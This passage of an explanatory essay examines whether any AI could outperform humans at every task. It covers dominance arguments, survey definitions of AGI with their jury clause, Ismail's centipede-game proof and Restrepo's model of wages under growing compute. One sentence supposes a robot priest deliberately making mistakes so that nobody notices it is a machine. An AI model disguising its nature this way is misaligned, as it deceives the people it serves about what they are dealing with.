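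His colleague Alice can follow this reasoning and still assert W, because W is about Lucas, not her. A chatbot can assert it too. Lucas can understand every step as well as Alice does, so studying more logic would not help him. He might say "Whiteley's sentence is true" instead, but that works only if calling a sentence true is different from asserting it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hofstadter thought that people in Lucas's position would not even believe the sentence. Martin and Engleman defended Lucas in *The Mind's I Has Two Eyes* (1990).

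W gives no reason to think that Lucas is a worse logician than Alice or that he has a different kind of mind. Whiteley argues that a machine's failure to prove its own G likewise gives no reason to think that it differs in kind from us.

Lucas could object that G is a statement of arithmetic, whereas W is about a named person, so only the machine is missing a piece of mathematics. That difference is real, but which piece is missing also depends on the machine. A second machine that has the first one's G as an extra axiom can prove G immediately, just as Alice can assert W. But the second machine has a sentence of its own that it cannot prove, and Alice cannot consistently assert "Alice cannot consistently assert this sentence".

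## The argument that no agent can outperform humans at everything

Only Maria can consent to Maria's operation, and no robot can give blood. Examples like these seem to prove that no machine could ever outperform people at everything:

1. There are tasks on which only humans can score.
2. An agent dominates humans only if it scores at least as well as they do on every task.
3. So no non-human agent dominates humans.

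The conclusion follows from the premises however capable the machine is, because the argument doesn't depend on its scores on other tasks. But much the same reasoning implies that no human can outperform a mouse at everything.

### A task for every agent

For every agent x, the set of tasks also includes one called "be x", on which x scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The other scores in this example are invented.

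| Task | Maria | Mouse | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics paper | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Finding the way out of a maze | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Be Maria | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be the mouse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Be the machine | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the first two tasks alone, the machine dominates Maria and the mouse, and Maria dominates the mouse. When the other three tasks are included, no agent dominates another. For example, Maria doesn't dominate the mouse because she does worse than it at being the mouse.

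For any two different agents x and y, x scores 1 on the task "be x" and y scores 0, so y does not dominate x. For example, a chess program does not dominate an earlier version of itself, even if it beats that version in every game.

This result holds for every pair of agents, so it isn't evidence of anything special about humans or machines. The machine doesn't dominate a pocket calculator either, so its not dominating Maria should give her little reassurance.

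There is a close parallel in metaphysics, where philosophers ask whether two different things could share all their properties. One could simply answer no, because if *a* and *b* are different things, only *a* has the property of being identical with *a*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* calls this difference a triviality. The question is hard, and worth asking, only if such properties are excluded.

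AI theorists found a similar result. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent dominates it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent and states that AIXI, the theoretical agent described earlier, meets it. But Leike and Hutter proved that every agent meets it when agents are compared across all computable environments, because no agent then dominates any other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random. Leike and Hutter concluded that Pareto optimality is a useless standard, not that every agent is as good as AIXI.

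The "buddy environments" in Leike and Hutter's proof reward actions regardless of which agent takes them, but no action can help a rival of x succeed at the task "be x".

A defender of the argument could reply that giving blood differs from being Maria because patients need blood. But a male mouse can father a litter of mice, which no human or machine can do, so humans don't dominate mice even without the "be" tasks. To count blood donation and ignore mouse breeding, the defender has to appeal to what people care about. That is reasonable, but a list of tasks chosen this way favours people from the start.

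### Whether being someone is a task

A juror has to hear the evidence and vote, and a blood donor has to turn up. But Maria doesn't have to do anything to succeed at being Maria. She succeeds even when she is asleep, and she cannot fail.

Some definitions of a task rule out "be Maria". In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task as an environment plus a rule that scores the history of what the agent observed and did. Two agents with the same history get the same score, so the definition excludes "be Maria". It also excludes jury service, because a court treats a citizen and a machine differently even if they behave identically. Majumdar chose the definition to prove theorems about AGI, so it isn't evidence that eligibility doesn't matter.

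Failing to be Maria doesn't show a lack of ability in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities describes an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, and being Maria isn't an action. But the entry also excludes understanding French, though it counts speaking French as an ability, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Excluding "be Maria" on these grounds would therefore also exclude understanding a proof, which mathematicians care about a great deal.

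It is also unclear whether the machine should score zero. In *Extended Intelligence*, David Barack and Andrew Jaegle point out that a rock is not an extremely bad tennis player, because it has no potential to play tennis. Perhaps a machine should likewise get no score for being Maria. It would then do neither worse than she does nor at least as well. If dominance requires a score on every task, the machine would still fail to dominate her, but only because of that requirement. For blood donation, a zero seems right, because a hospital that needs blood gets none from a robot.

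### Wins and ties

The first premise requires tasks at which people do better than the machine, because a machine that ties with people at some tasks and beats them at all the others still dominates them. The table applies this requirement to tasks from earlier sections, assuming the machine is as good as its situation allows.

| Task | Result for the machine | Does it prevent dominance? |
|---|---|---|
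| Noughts and crosses against a careful player | Tie | No |
| Reproducing one woman's answers to a questionnaire | Tie with her | No |
| Passing for human in a short chat | Win | No |
| Writing a poem that readers like | Win | No |
| Knitting a jumper for a buyer who adds two points for human origin | Win if its jumper is more than two points better | Only if it can't get that far ahead |
| Giving blood | Loss | Yes, with present technology |
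| Serving on a US federal jury | Loss | Yes, under present law |
| Consenting to Maria's operation | Loss to Maria, tie with everyone else | Only in the comparison with Maria |
| Being Maria | Loss to Maria, tie with everyone else | Only in the comparison with Maria |

Tasks whose goal is to resemble or please people therefore don't support the argument. It has to rely on tasks that require a human body, legal standing or one particular person.

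The last column also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Being unable to serve on a jury doesn't stop the machine from dominating the Canadian lawyer who can't serve either, and being unable to give blood doesn't stop it from dominating people whom blood banks turn away. Only Maria can give Maria's consent, so that task stops the machine from dominating her but no one else.

Most adults can consent to their own operations, though, so the defender could put one such task on the list for each of them, and no machine would then dominate any of these adults. Consent is something a person does, unlike simply being Maria, and mice can't give it, so this version doesn't protect mice from being dominated. It may be the best version of the argument, but it shows that people have authority over their own bodies, not that they are better than the machine at any skill. It also doesn't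 cover small children, whose parents consent for them.

### Whether one loss should matter

The second premise is true by definition, since it only states what dominance requires. But people may not have dominance in mind when they imagine a machine that outperforms them at everything.

Philosophers of religion faced a similar choice in defining omnipotence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on omnipotence, one sense of the word is maximal power, meaning that no being could have more power overall. A maximally powerful being might still be unable to bring about something that a less powerful being can. By analogy, a machine that can't give blood could still outperform humans overall.

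The word "overall" seems to bring back the problem of how to weigh tasks against each other. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* avoids numerical weights by treating each environment as a voter that backs whichever agent does better in it. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting theory implies that any rule meeting two seemingly mild conditions makes one voter a dictator, so a single task would decide every comparison. With infinitely many voters, some rules that meet these conditions have no dictator. Under such a rule, an agent that does better in all but finitely many environments always wins, so losing at "be Maria" would not affect the machine's overall result.

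Mathematicians can prove that such rules exist, but nobody can write one down. If each agent does better than the other in infinitely many environments, different rules can pick different winners, so choosing a rule is as arbitrary as choosing weights.

### Ismail's impossibility theorem

The economist Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, argues that superhuman AI is impossible under certain conditions, but without using any task that depends on who performs it. The human and the AI are opponents in two-player games. One outperforms the other in a game by earning more on average when they play each role equally often. An AI is superhuman if

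- it outperforms the human in at least one game,
- the human does not outperform it in any game, and
- human experts would not judge its strategy below average in any game.

The first two conditions resemble dominance, and the third adds human judgment. Ismail then makes three assumptions:

- **Access:** the human can read and copy the AI's program, and so knows its strategy, but cannot change it.
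- **Rationality:** the human chooses whatever earns them the most against that strategy.
- **Freedom of the Mind:** the AI cannot copy the human's brain to predict what the human will do.

Knowing an opponent's strategy doesn't guarantee a win. In rock-paper-scissors, an AI can protect itself by choosing at random, even if its opponent knows that it does so. In *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, Ismail (2024) therefore needed a game in which the safe strategy looks bad. Ismail argues that a general AI should be superhuman at games like this too, where it isn't clear what counts as winning.

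The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the money on offer grows. Suppose there are ten turns. Whoever stops on turn n gets n + 1 pounds, and the other player gets n − 1. If nobody ever stops, the player who had the last turn gets £10 and the other gets £12.

On turn 10, a player gets £11 for stopping and only £10 for continuing, so a player who wants the most money will stop. The other player can foresee this on turn 9 and does better by stopping then, which earns £10 instead of £9. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn, so the first player should stop at once and take £2, leaving the other with nothing. But Ismail cites many experiments in which people overwhelmingly continued at their first opportunity and earned much more as a result.

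The proof then runs as follows:

1. An AI that stops at once earns far less than people usually do, so experts would judge its strategy below average. A superhuman AI must therefore be willing to continue.
2. The human reads the program, sees when it will stop, and stops one turn earlier. If the AI plans to stop on turn 9, the human stops on turn 8 and gets £9 to the AI's £7.
3. The AI cannot predict this and stop even earlier.
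4. So the human outperforms the AI, which means that it isn't superhuman.

The proof depends on the experts. If both players always stopped immediately, each would get £2 when moving first and nothing when moving second, so they would tie. Without the third condition, an AI could play this way and the human would never outperform it. The experts rule out this strategy because people do better with one another by taking a risk.

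The second step works if the AI's moves are fixed in advance, but Ismail also allows the AI to randomise. Suppose the AI moves first and plans to stop on turn 9 with 60 percent probability. A human who stops on turn 8 gets £9. One who waits gets £8 if the AI stops and £11 if it doesn't, which is £9.20 on average. The AI then gets £10 or £9, which is £9.60 on average. A human who wants as much money as possible, as Ismail assumes, will wait and end up behind the AI on average.

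When the human moves first, the AI can do the same by stopping on turn 8 with 60 percent probability and otherwise on turn 10. The human then averages £8.20 and the AI £8.60. With these payoffs, the proof works only if the human would rather beat the AI than earn more, or can foresee its random choices.

Even if the theorem holds, the human's advantage comes from seeing the AI's plan while hiding their own, not from being human. The payoffs depend only on the moves, so a second program with the same access would have the same advantage. Ismail accepts that superhuman AI may be possible if any of the three assumptions is false, for instance if a company keeps its program secret. The paper therefore recommends wide access to AI research and strict regulation of digital copies of human brains, which would be unnecessary if being human were enough to guarantee the advantage.

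### Agents in different surroundings

Barack and Jaegle also think that AGI "in the strict sense" is impossible, because intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. They imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease who can still find his way around Manhattan, though slowly, because its streets form a regular grid. He would do much better with a notebook of directions, and he would be lost in a forest with neither a grid nor a notebook.

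They consider the objection that someone might build a machine better than the smartest human at every task people now do. They reply that building it would also change people's surroundings. People would then live in a world containing the machine and everything that made it possible, so comparing it with the people of today would be unfair.

They are right that the comparison should say which tools people may use. Someone who can consult the machine during a mathematics exam may score as well as it does. But the person will only tie with the machine unless they add something it lacks, as Kasparov once hoped people would in chess.

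Barack and Jaegle also accept that one can compare two agents on a particular task if one specifies their surroundings. Dominance requires only a series of such comparisons, so their argument doesn't rule out a machine that does at least as well as people at each task on a list.

### An agent that can learn whatever others can

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans do not meet this definition and can be outperformed. AI systems can tell from a picture of a person's retina whether they smoke, and Yampolskiy thinks that people could not learn to do this efficiently. He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people,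 although no information would be lost.

Yampolskiy adds that humans don't even have all the abilities of other animals, while a true AGI would have every ability any agent could learn. He argues that a computer can run any algorithm a person uses, and that one machine could combine the skills of many specialists, whereas people can't simply copy skills from one another.

This could be true even if no agent can outperform humans at everything, because Yampolskiy's definition covers only what agents can learn. Nobody learns to be Maria or to have human blood, so a machine could be fully general in his sense and still fail at both.

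An agent that can learn every task also won't necessarily outperform other agents on those tasks. In Leike and Hutter's buddy environments, one wrong choice means no reward ever again. An agent that would learn the right choice from its mistake can't use what it learned, while a much simpler agent may happen to choose correctly the first time.

Majumdar's paper contains a more general objection to the idea of a system that can solve any problem. Taken literally, "any problem" includes problems that no program can solve, such as working out for every program whether it will eventually stop. If it means only some problems, whether a system could solve them all depends on which ones are chosen. Yampolskiy takes the second option by restricting his claim to what agents can learn efficiently. His AGI is by definition as capable as any other agent at those tasks, and the open question is whether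 anyone could build it. His argument about algorithms assumes that people follow an algorithm in everything they learn to do, which Lucas would have denied.

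## Leaving human-only tasks out of the comparison

If tasks such as "be Maria" count, no agent outperforms any other at everything, so a useful definition of advanced AI has to leave some tasks out. Most definitions do this with a loose word such as "virtually" or "most". The definition in a well-known survey of AI researchers is more explicit.

### The jury clause

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", giving the example of being accepted as a juror. They also asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could do a job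 counts even if nobody uses it. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, used the same wording in its 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The clause removes aspects of tasks rather than whole tasks. A machine can meet the definition even if no court would accept it as a juror, but not if it is worse than people at judging evidence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that instead left out whole tasks that are "legally or culturally restricted to humans", such as jury service.

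The difference matters if machines are bad at the work. Suppose a machine reaches the wrong verdict in 30 of 100 mock trials and human jurors do so in 20. The machine falls short under Grace and colleagues' definition, but the result doesn't count under Zhang and colleagues' definition, which leaves jury service out of the comparison.

The word "intrinsically" doesn't clearly fit the survey's own example. Machines can't be jurors because of a law, which lawmakers could change, so the human advantage is arguably not intrinsic. Giving blood would have been a clearer example. Without it, one respondent might ignore blood donation while another might think that machines must first supply a good substitute, so the two would be forecasting different events.

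### How other definitions allow exceptions

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have explained "most", which could mean most professions or the professions most people work in. A machine could master hundreds of rare professions without being able to drive a lorry or clean a house.

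OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out that this treats other work as less valuable. The definition leaves out unpaid work such as looking after one's own children, but it includes the work of judges and priests, who are paid. A machine that can't do their work can meet the definition only because it says "most".

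Definitions of AGI also differ on whether to include physical work. A 2023 Google DeepMind framework, *Levels of AGI*, leaves it out, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize the framework for not explaining why. By contrast, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The word "cognitive" excludes tasks that require a human body, such as giving blood. The word "essentially" matters more in a ban than in a forecast, because without it a company could claim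 that its system was exempt if it failed at one trivial task.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares superintelligence with large organisations instead of individuals. This is a much higher standard, because an organisation can employ both the best translator and the best chess player. The report excludes legal limits on what AI may do from its scope.

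| Definition | Tasks covered | Human standard | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Aspects where being human is an intrinsic advantage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | Tasks restricted to humans, and up to a tenth of the rest |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | A minority of professions |
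| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans | Unpaid work and a minority of paid work |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Virtually all domains of interest | Human cognitive performance | A few domains, and any that are not of interest |
| October 2025 statement | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | Physical tasks and a few cognitive ones |
| Genewein and colleagues | A very broad spectrum of tasks | Large organisations | An unstated remainder |

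A capable enough machine could meet any of these definitions without serving on a jury. The definitions differ much more in how many failures at ordinary tasks they allow. Under OpenAI's wording, a machine could be worse than people at two-fifths of all paid work and still be AGI. Grace and colleagues' wording allows no such failures. Like Good's definition, it even rules out a machine that ties with people at noughts and crosses if read literally, though respondents presumably didn't read it that way.

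### Splitting up a juror's work

Applying the jury clause requires splitting jury service into parts. A juror has to be seated, weigh the evidence, try to persuade the other jurors and give a verdict that binds the defendant.

Being seated on a jury depends on citizenship, age and residence, so the comparison leaves that out but still includes weighing evidence. Researchers could show machines and mock jurors recordings of old trials in which DNA evidence later established who was guilty, and count the mistakes each group makes. Such cases are unusual, so the result might not hold for trials in general, but the comparison would be fair for those cases.

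Persuading other jurors is a mixed case. Suppose the jurors deliberate by typed message and don't know which of them is a machine. If the machine wins people over to the right verdict as often as a good human juror does, but loses influence when they learn it is a machine, the clause excludes that loss from the comparison. If it convinces nobody even when it is anonymous, it is bad at persuading people, and the failure counts against it.

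The comparison leaves out the binding force of the verdict because that comes from the juror's legal status. It still includes deciding how to vote, which is part of weighing the evidence. Jurors spend most of their time on the tasks that remain, so the clause excludes much less than it might seem to. No one could claim that a machine had met the definition for jury service without first comparing it with jurors on evidence and argument.

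### Three tests for leaving something out

Jury service is fairly easy to split up because the law states who is eligible. In less clear cases, it helps to change one thing at a time and ask whether the score changes:

- Hide who performed the task.
- Swap in another competent human.
- Change only the law or the rules.

If a machine does better when nobody knows it's a machine, the improvement shows how much of its deficit came from its identity, and only that much should be left out of the comparison. If another competent human would also fail, as Maria's brother does when he tries to consent for her, only one particular person can do the task, so it isn't evidence about humans in general. If a new law alone would let the machine succeed, it lacked permission rather than ability. Any deficit that remains after these exclusions is real and belongs in the comparison.

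| Task | Hide the performer | Swap in another human | Change only the rules | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a patient by text | People rate AI's replies higher | Little change if the new person is as good | AI gains permission, but its replies are the same | The legal bar and the wish for a human |
| Teaching algebra | Unknown, but testable | Pupils may learn less at first | AI gains permission, but pupils learn no more | The licence and any effect of knowing the teacher is a machine |
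| Running 100 metres fast | No change | No change if the new runner is as fast | No change | Nothing |
| Winning a human 100-metre title | A disguised robot might win | No change if the new runner is as fast | Robots can enter, but the title is no longer a human one | The title |

Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy. Repealing the ban would let chatbots treat patients there, but it would not make the treatment any better. So if patients got worse results from chatbots than from therapists, the ban would not explain the difference. Researchers could test whether patients do worse because they know they are talking to a machine by running a trial over text and not telling patients whether the therapist is a person or a chatbot.

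Even if a patient notices no difference when the experiment hides whether a person or an AI is treating him, there may still be a difference that matters to him, because he may have wanted a human who cared.

Pupils may work harder for a human teacher whose opinion they care about. A school could test this by having an AI teach classes through a lifelike on-screen avatar and telling half of them that the teacher was human. If those classes learned more, the belief that their teacher was human would explain the difference. If both groups learned less than classes taught on screen by a real human, the AI would be worse at teaching.

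A regular teacher's knowledge of the pupils comes from spending time with the class, not from being human. A substitute teacher lacks it, and a machine that taught the same class for a year might acquire it.

In sport, running 100 metres in a given time can stay in the comparison, because a robot can be timed too. For the human 100 metres title, asking whether a robot could win if the rules let it enter gives a misleading answer, because letting robots in would change the task, as it would for the human marathon. One therefore also has to ask whether the people who care about the task would accept the new version.

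### A study that combines the reasons

Economists who estimate what AI could do at work have to make similar distinctions. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, whose first version appeared in 2025, took 19,281 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had a language model split them into 99,157 subtasks. Three models then judged whether people had an advantage over AI at each subtask. The answer was to be yes if

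- a human does it more effectively,
- the law or an institution requires a human, or
- it loses its value if AI does it.

For AI agents, the most advanced stage of AI in the study, people had the advantage on 79 percent of working time in one model's answers and 45 percent in another's. Because a "yes" can rest on any of the three reasons, these shares don't separate the work people do better from the work the law reserves for them. The two figures are also too far apart for either to be a reliable estimate.

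The models also sorted each advantage by type. Therapy was an example of work that depends on a relationship. Ruling as a judge and leading a classroom discussion were both examples of work that needs institutional authority, though a classroom discussion requires a human only because people expect one.

Tax preparation shows how legal requirements get mixed with questions of ability and client preference. In estimates by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models, people had the advantage over early chatbots for 80 percent of the time it takes to prepare a return, and over AI that could reason through several steps for 20 percent. That 20 percent consisted of talking to the client (12 percent) and authorising the return (8 percent). A change in the law could let AI authorise the return. People's advantage in talking to clients may come from ability or from what clients want, and someone would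 have to test whether it exists.

The study couldn't test it, because the models worked from a written description of what AI agents can do. According to that description, agents "cannot build trust, empathy, or interpersonal rapport" and can't replace work that requires legal authority, so a model that followed it had to leave the client to a human. This makes the shares poor evidence of a lasting human advantage, though it matters less for the study's main purpose of comparing occupations with one another as AI improves.

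Dominski and colleagues also scored tasks on what the technology could do without economic, regulatory or organisational constraints. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average task scored 55.4 for AI agents without these constraints and 43.6 with them. But the judgment about human advantage makes up a third of both scores, so some legal barriers lower even the higher one.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of which work people could delegate to AI agents, uses a cleaner method, with a scoring guide that rates what an agent can do and separately records whether law, licensing or professional liability requires a human to do the work or sign it off. Readers can then tell whether an agent is unable to do a task or just not allowed to.

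### Whether leaving tasks out begs the question

A critic could say that any machine will outperform people at everything once its defenders have removed the tasks it fails. This is right if they choose the exceptions by looking at the results. If they remove every task at which people do better, the machine will always do at least as well as people on the tasks that are left. Even a pocket calculator would then dominate humans, since conversation would be removed and long multiplication kept.

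The exceptions therefore need a reason that doesn't depend on whether people or machines perform better. A court's rule admitting only citizens is such a reason, because it would exclude a machine however well or badly it weighed evidence. "Machines lack the human touch" doesn't qualify until someone explains what the human touch does.

Experienced nurses, for example, can tell from a patient's face and movements that something is wrong. A company whose robot missed these signs might call this ability intrinsically human and leave it out of the comparison. But researchers could show the same videos to nurses and to the robot and count how many patients in distress each missed. If the robot missed more, it would be worse at an important part of nursing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the more general worry that a definition will settle a question that needs evidence.

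The other half of the charge is that the exceptions may be what people value most. Someone might care more about having a human priest than about all office work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI involves choices like this about what is worth doing, and that calling the choices technical hides them. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI outperforms people at everything that matters, but a weaker one to a claim about ability, because we can compare only the sermons without implying that the priest's humanity is unimportant to the congregation.

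*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep for themselves although machines could do it. The paper also cites Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs on why such jobs might not last. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people could become hard to defend. A robot priest that understood people better than any human priest might do the job perfectly, or deliberately make a few mistakes so that nobody would notice it was a robot.

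Much of the dispute would disappear if people who claim that AI does better than humans at every task listed their exceptions. The claim can't be true while only humans can serve on juries, but it could be true with an exception for being accepted in roles reserved for humans.

### Forecasts for tasks and for occupations

Grace and colleagues' survey also shows how much wording can matter. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Both questions included the jury clause.

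| Forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better, they should be able to do every occupation better at about the same time. The jury clause can't explain the gap by itself, since it was in both questions. Respondents may have found it easier to ignore the human part of a task than of a whole occupation, but the occupations they expected to be among the last to be automated don't suggest this. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management, and the arts, media and sport. Neither law nor religious work was in the top five. However, the survey had just asked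 them about AI researchers, which may have made them think of computing.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have forecast when people would adopt the machines, although the question was about when the machines would be good enough. One reader of *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a blog post about the gap, made the second mistake when he expected full automation to come slightly later because of costs and legal constraints.

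These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues had listed an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems.

A newer group of forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task much sooner. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half expected it by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040. But many were junior AI professionals with views common among people who worry about AI safety, whereas Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The earlier dates may therefore reflect who answered as well as changes since 2023.

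## Whether human-only tasks limit growth, wages or power

Tasks such as jury service can matter even if a definition of AGI leaves them out. If some tasks will always need people, they might hold back economic growth, keep wages up or stop machines from taking control. In economists' models of growth and wages, the results depend heavily on how much people want things that only other people can provide. Power is harder to model, because a machine that can't hold an office may still influence the person who does.

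### Keeping work that machines do better

People could still have jobs even if machines did every task better and nobody cared who did the work. The reason is comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. Suppose that in an hour a robot can cook 20 meals or translate 10 pages, and a person can cook 4 meals or translate 1 page. If the person cooks for an hour, the 4 meals save the robot 12 minutes, enough to translate 2 pages. If the person translates instead, the page saves the robot only 6 minutes. So it makes sense to employ the person as a cook, even though the robot cooks five times as fast.

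People in an automated economy may therefore have jobs only because the robots are being used for other work, so high employment would not show that any task needs a human. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If a robot costs £5 an hour, the 12 minutes of robot time that the cook saves are worth £1, and no employer would pay the cook more than that.

Even the £1 figure depends on people fitting easily into work organised around machines. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel suggests they may not, because the machines could think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. His guest Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, agrees and adds that one slow or unreliable human step could lower the quality of the whole product.

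### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages when computing power, or "compute", keeps growing. He discloses that he has been on the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

In his model, α(ω) is the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of human work of type ω. In the example above, α is 12 minutes of robot time for an hour of cooking and 6 minutes for an hour of translation. If no amount of compute could replace the work, α is infinite. The economy has AGI once α is finite for every kind of valuable work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate all valuable work, but some of it may take so much compute that automating it isn't worthwhile.

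Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited economic growth requires either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it to grow without limit too. His possible examples include food and energy production, science, logistics and policing. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow without limit while both of those stay bounded. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

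The main results follow in four steps:

1. The total amount of compute grows without limit, by assumption.
2. If only people did some bottleneck work, the amount of it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew. Using compute for that work would eventually pay, however high α is. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people.
3. From then on, an extra worker is worth only the compute that they save.
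4. Wages can't rise above the cost of that compute, while total output keeps growing. The share of income that goes to workers, known as the labour share, falls towards zero.

If all work is a bottleneck, total output comes to

Y = A(Q + C)

Here Q is the total amount of compute, C is the compute it would take to replace all workers at the tasks where they save the most compute, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The labour share is C/(Q + C). It is 50 percent when Q equals C, and 1 percent when Q is 99 times C.

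Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹, equivalent to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites a speculative long-run figure of 10⁵⁴, which would make the combined computing power of ten billion human brains negligible.

The limit on wages also applies to people who do supplementary work. If potters charged more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, their customers would switch to machines. Restrepo expects some of this work to stay with people because enough of them are willing to do it cheaply.

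Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, consider a future in which machines drive down wages until labour is economically redundant. In Restrepo's model, labour keeps its value because compute stays scarce, and total wages end up at least as high as before computers existed. This is because a small group of workers, say 1 percent, could move to a zone without AGI, work as people did before, and produce as much as they used to. If that were more than they added to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient.

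This argument covers workers as a group, so many individuals could still lose. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone needed land or energy, people there would have to outbid the AGI economy for it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, that today's economy is already partly automated, so comparing the AGI economy with one that has no automation doesn't show whether today's workers would gain. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

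The order in which machines learn tasks also affects pay. If compute is the main constraint, Restrepo's model predicts gradual changes and rising total wages. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, the people who can do them may earn a large premium for a few years, then lose it abruptly when a program can do the same work.

In this model, human-only tasks would limit growth only if they were bottlenecks. Jury service probably isn't one, since an economy can grow a lot without holding more trials. But Restrepo counts decision-making as a possible bottleneck, and a law could require a person to approve every important decision a machine makes. The economy could then grow no faster than people could approve decisions.

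### Whether compute can make up for a missing human touch

Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out human-only tasks because it requires that AI can do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute, α. He defends this with the example of an AI therapist that could match the best human therapists, know the patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour. He doubts that many patients would still insist on a human. If they value the human touch, he treats this as a higher α, meaning that the AI needs more compute to make up for what it lacks.

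This works for buyers who would give up human origin for enough quality, like the person who adds two points to the score of a hand-knitted jumper, but not when part of what people pay for is that a human does the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional sport, whose value depends on human struggle, achievement and connection. Giving a robot a million times more compute brings it no closer to winning a human marathon, so α is infinite and AGI in Restrepo's sense can never be reached.

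Thompson and colleagues don't think this saves human workers from being left behind by growth. They propose a weaker definition, under which AGI exists if there is some set of tasks such that

- machines can do every task in the set with a finite amount of compute, and
- output can grow without limit if the amount of work done on all of these tasks does.

If machines can grow food, generate power and do science, the economy can grow while sport is left to humans.

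An infinite α does affect wages, though. Restrepo's upper limit on pay is the cost of replacing the worker with compute, so there is no such limit for a worker whom compute can't replace. Footballers' pay could keep rising as their fans got richer. How far it rose would depend on how much of their extra money fans spent on football rather than on things made by machines.

Thompson and colleagues also point out that some people want to do creative or challenging work themselves. Full automation would leave them worse off unless AI could offer something as fulfilling in its place. But their wanting to do the work doesn't by itself mean that anyone would pay them for it.

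### An example with a fixed supply of human services

Suppose that people can buy two things. Human services are in fixed supply, at 1 unit, because there are only so many people with so many hours. Machines make M units of automated goods without any human labour. If people give both equal weight, a standard formula for their welfare is

U = [½ + ½ · M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

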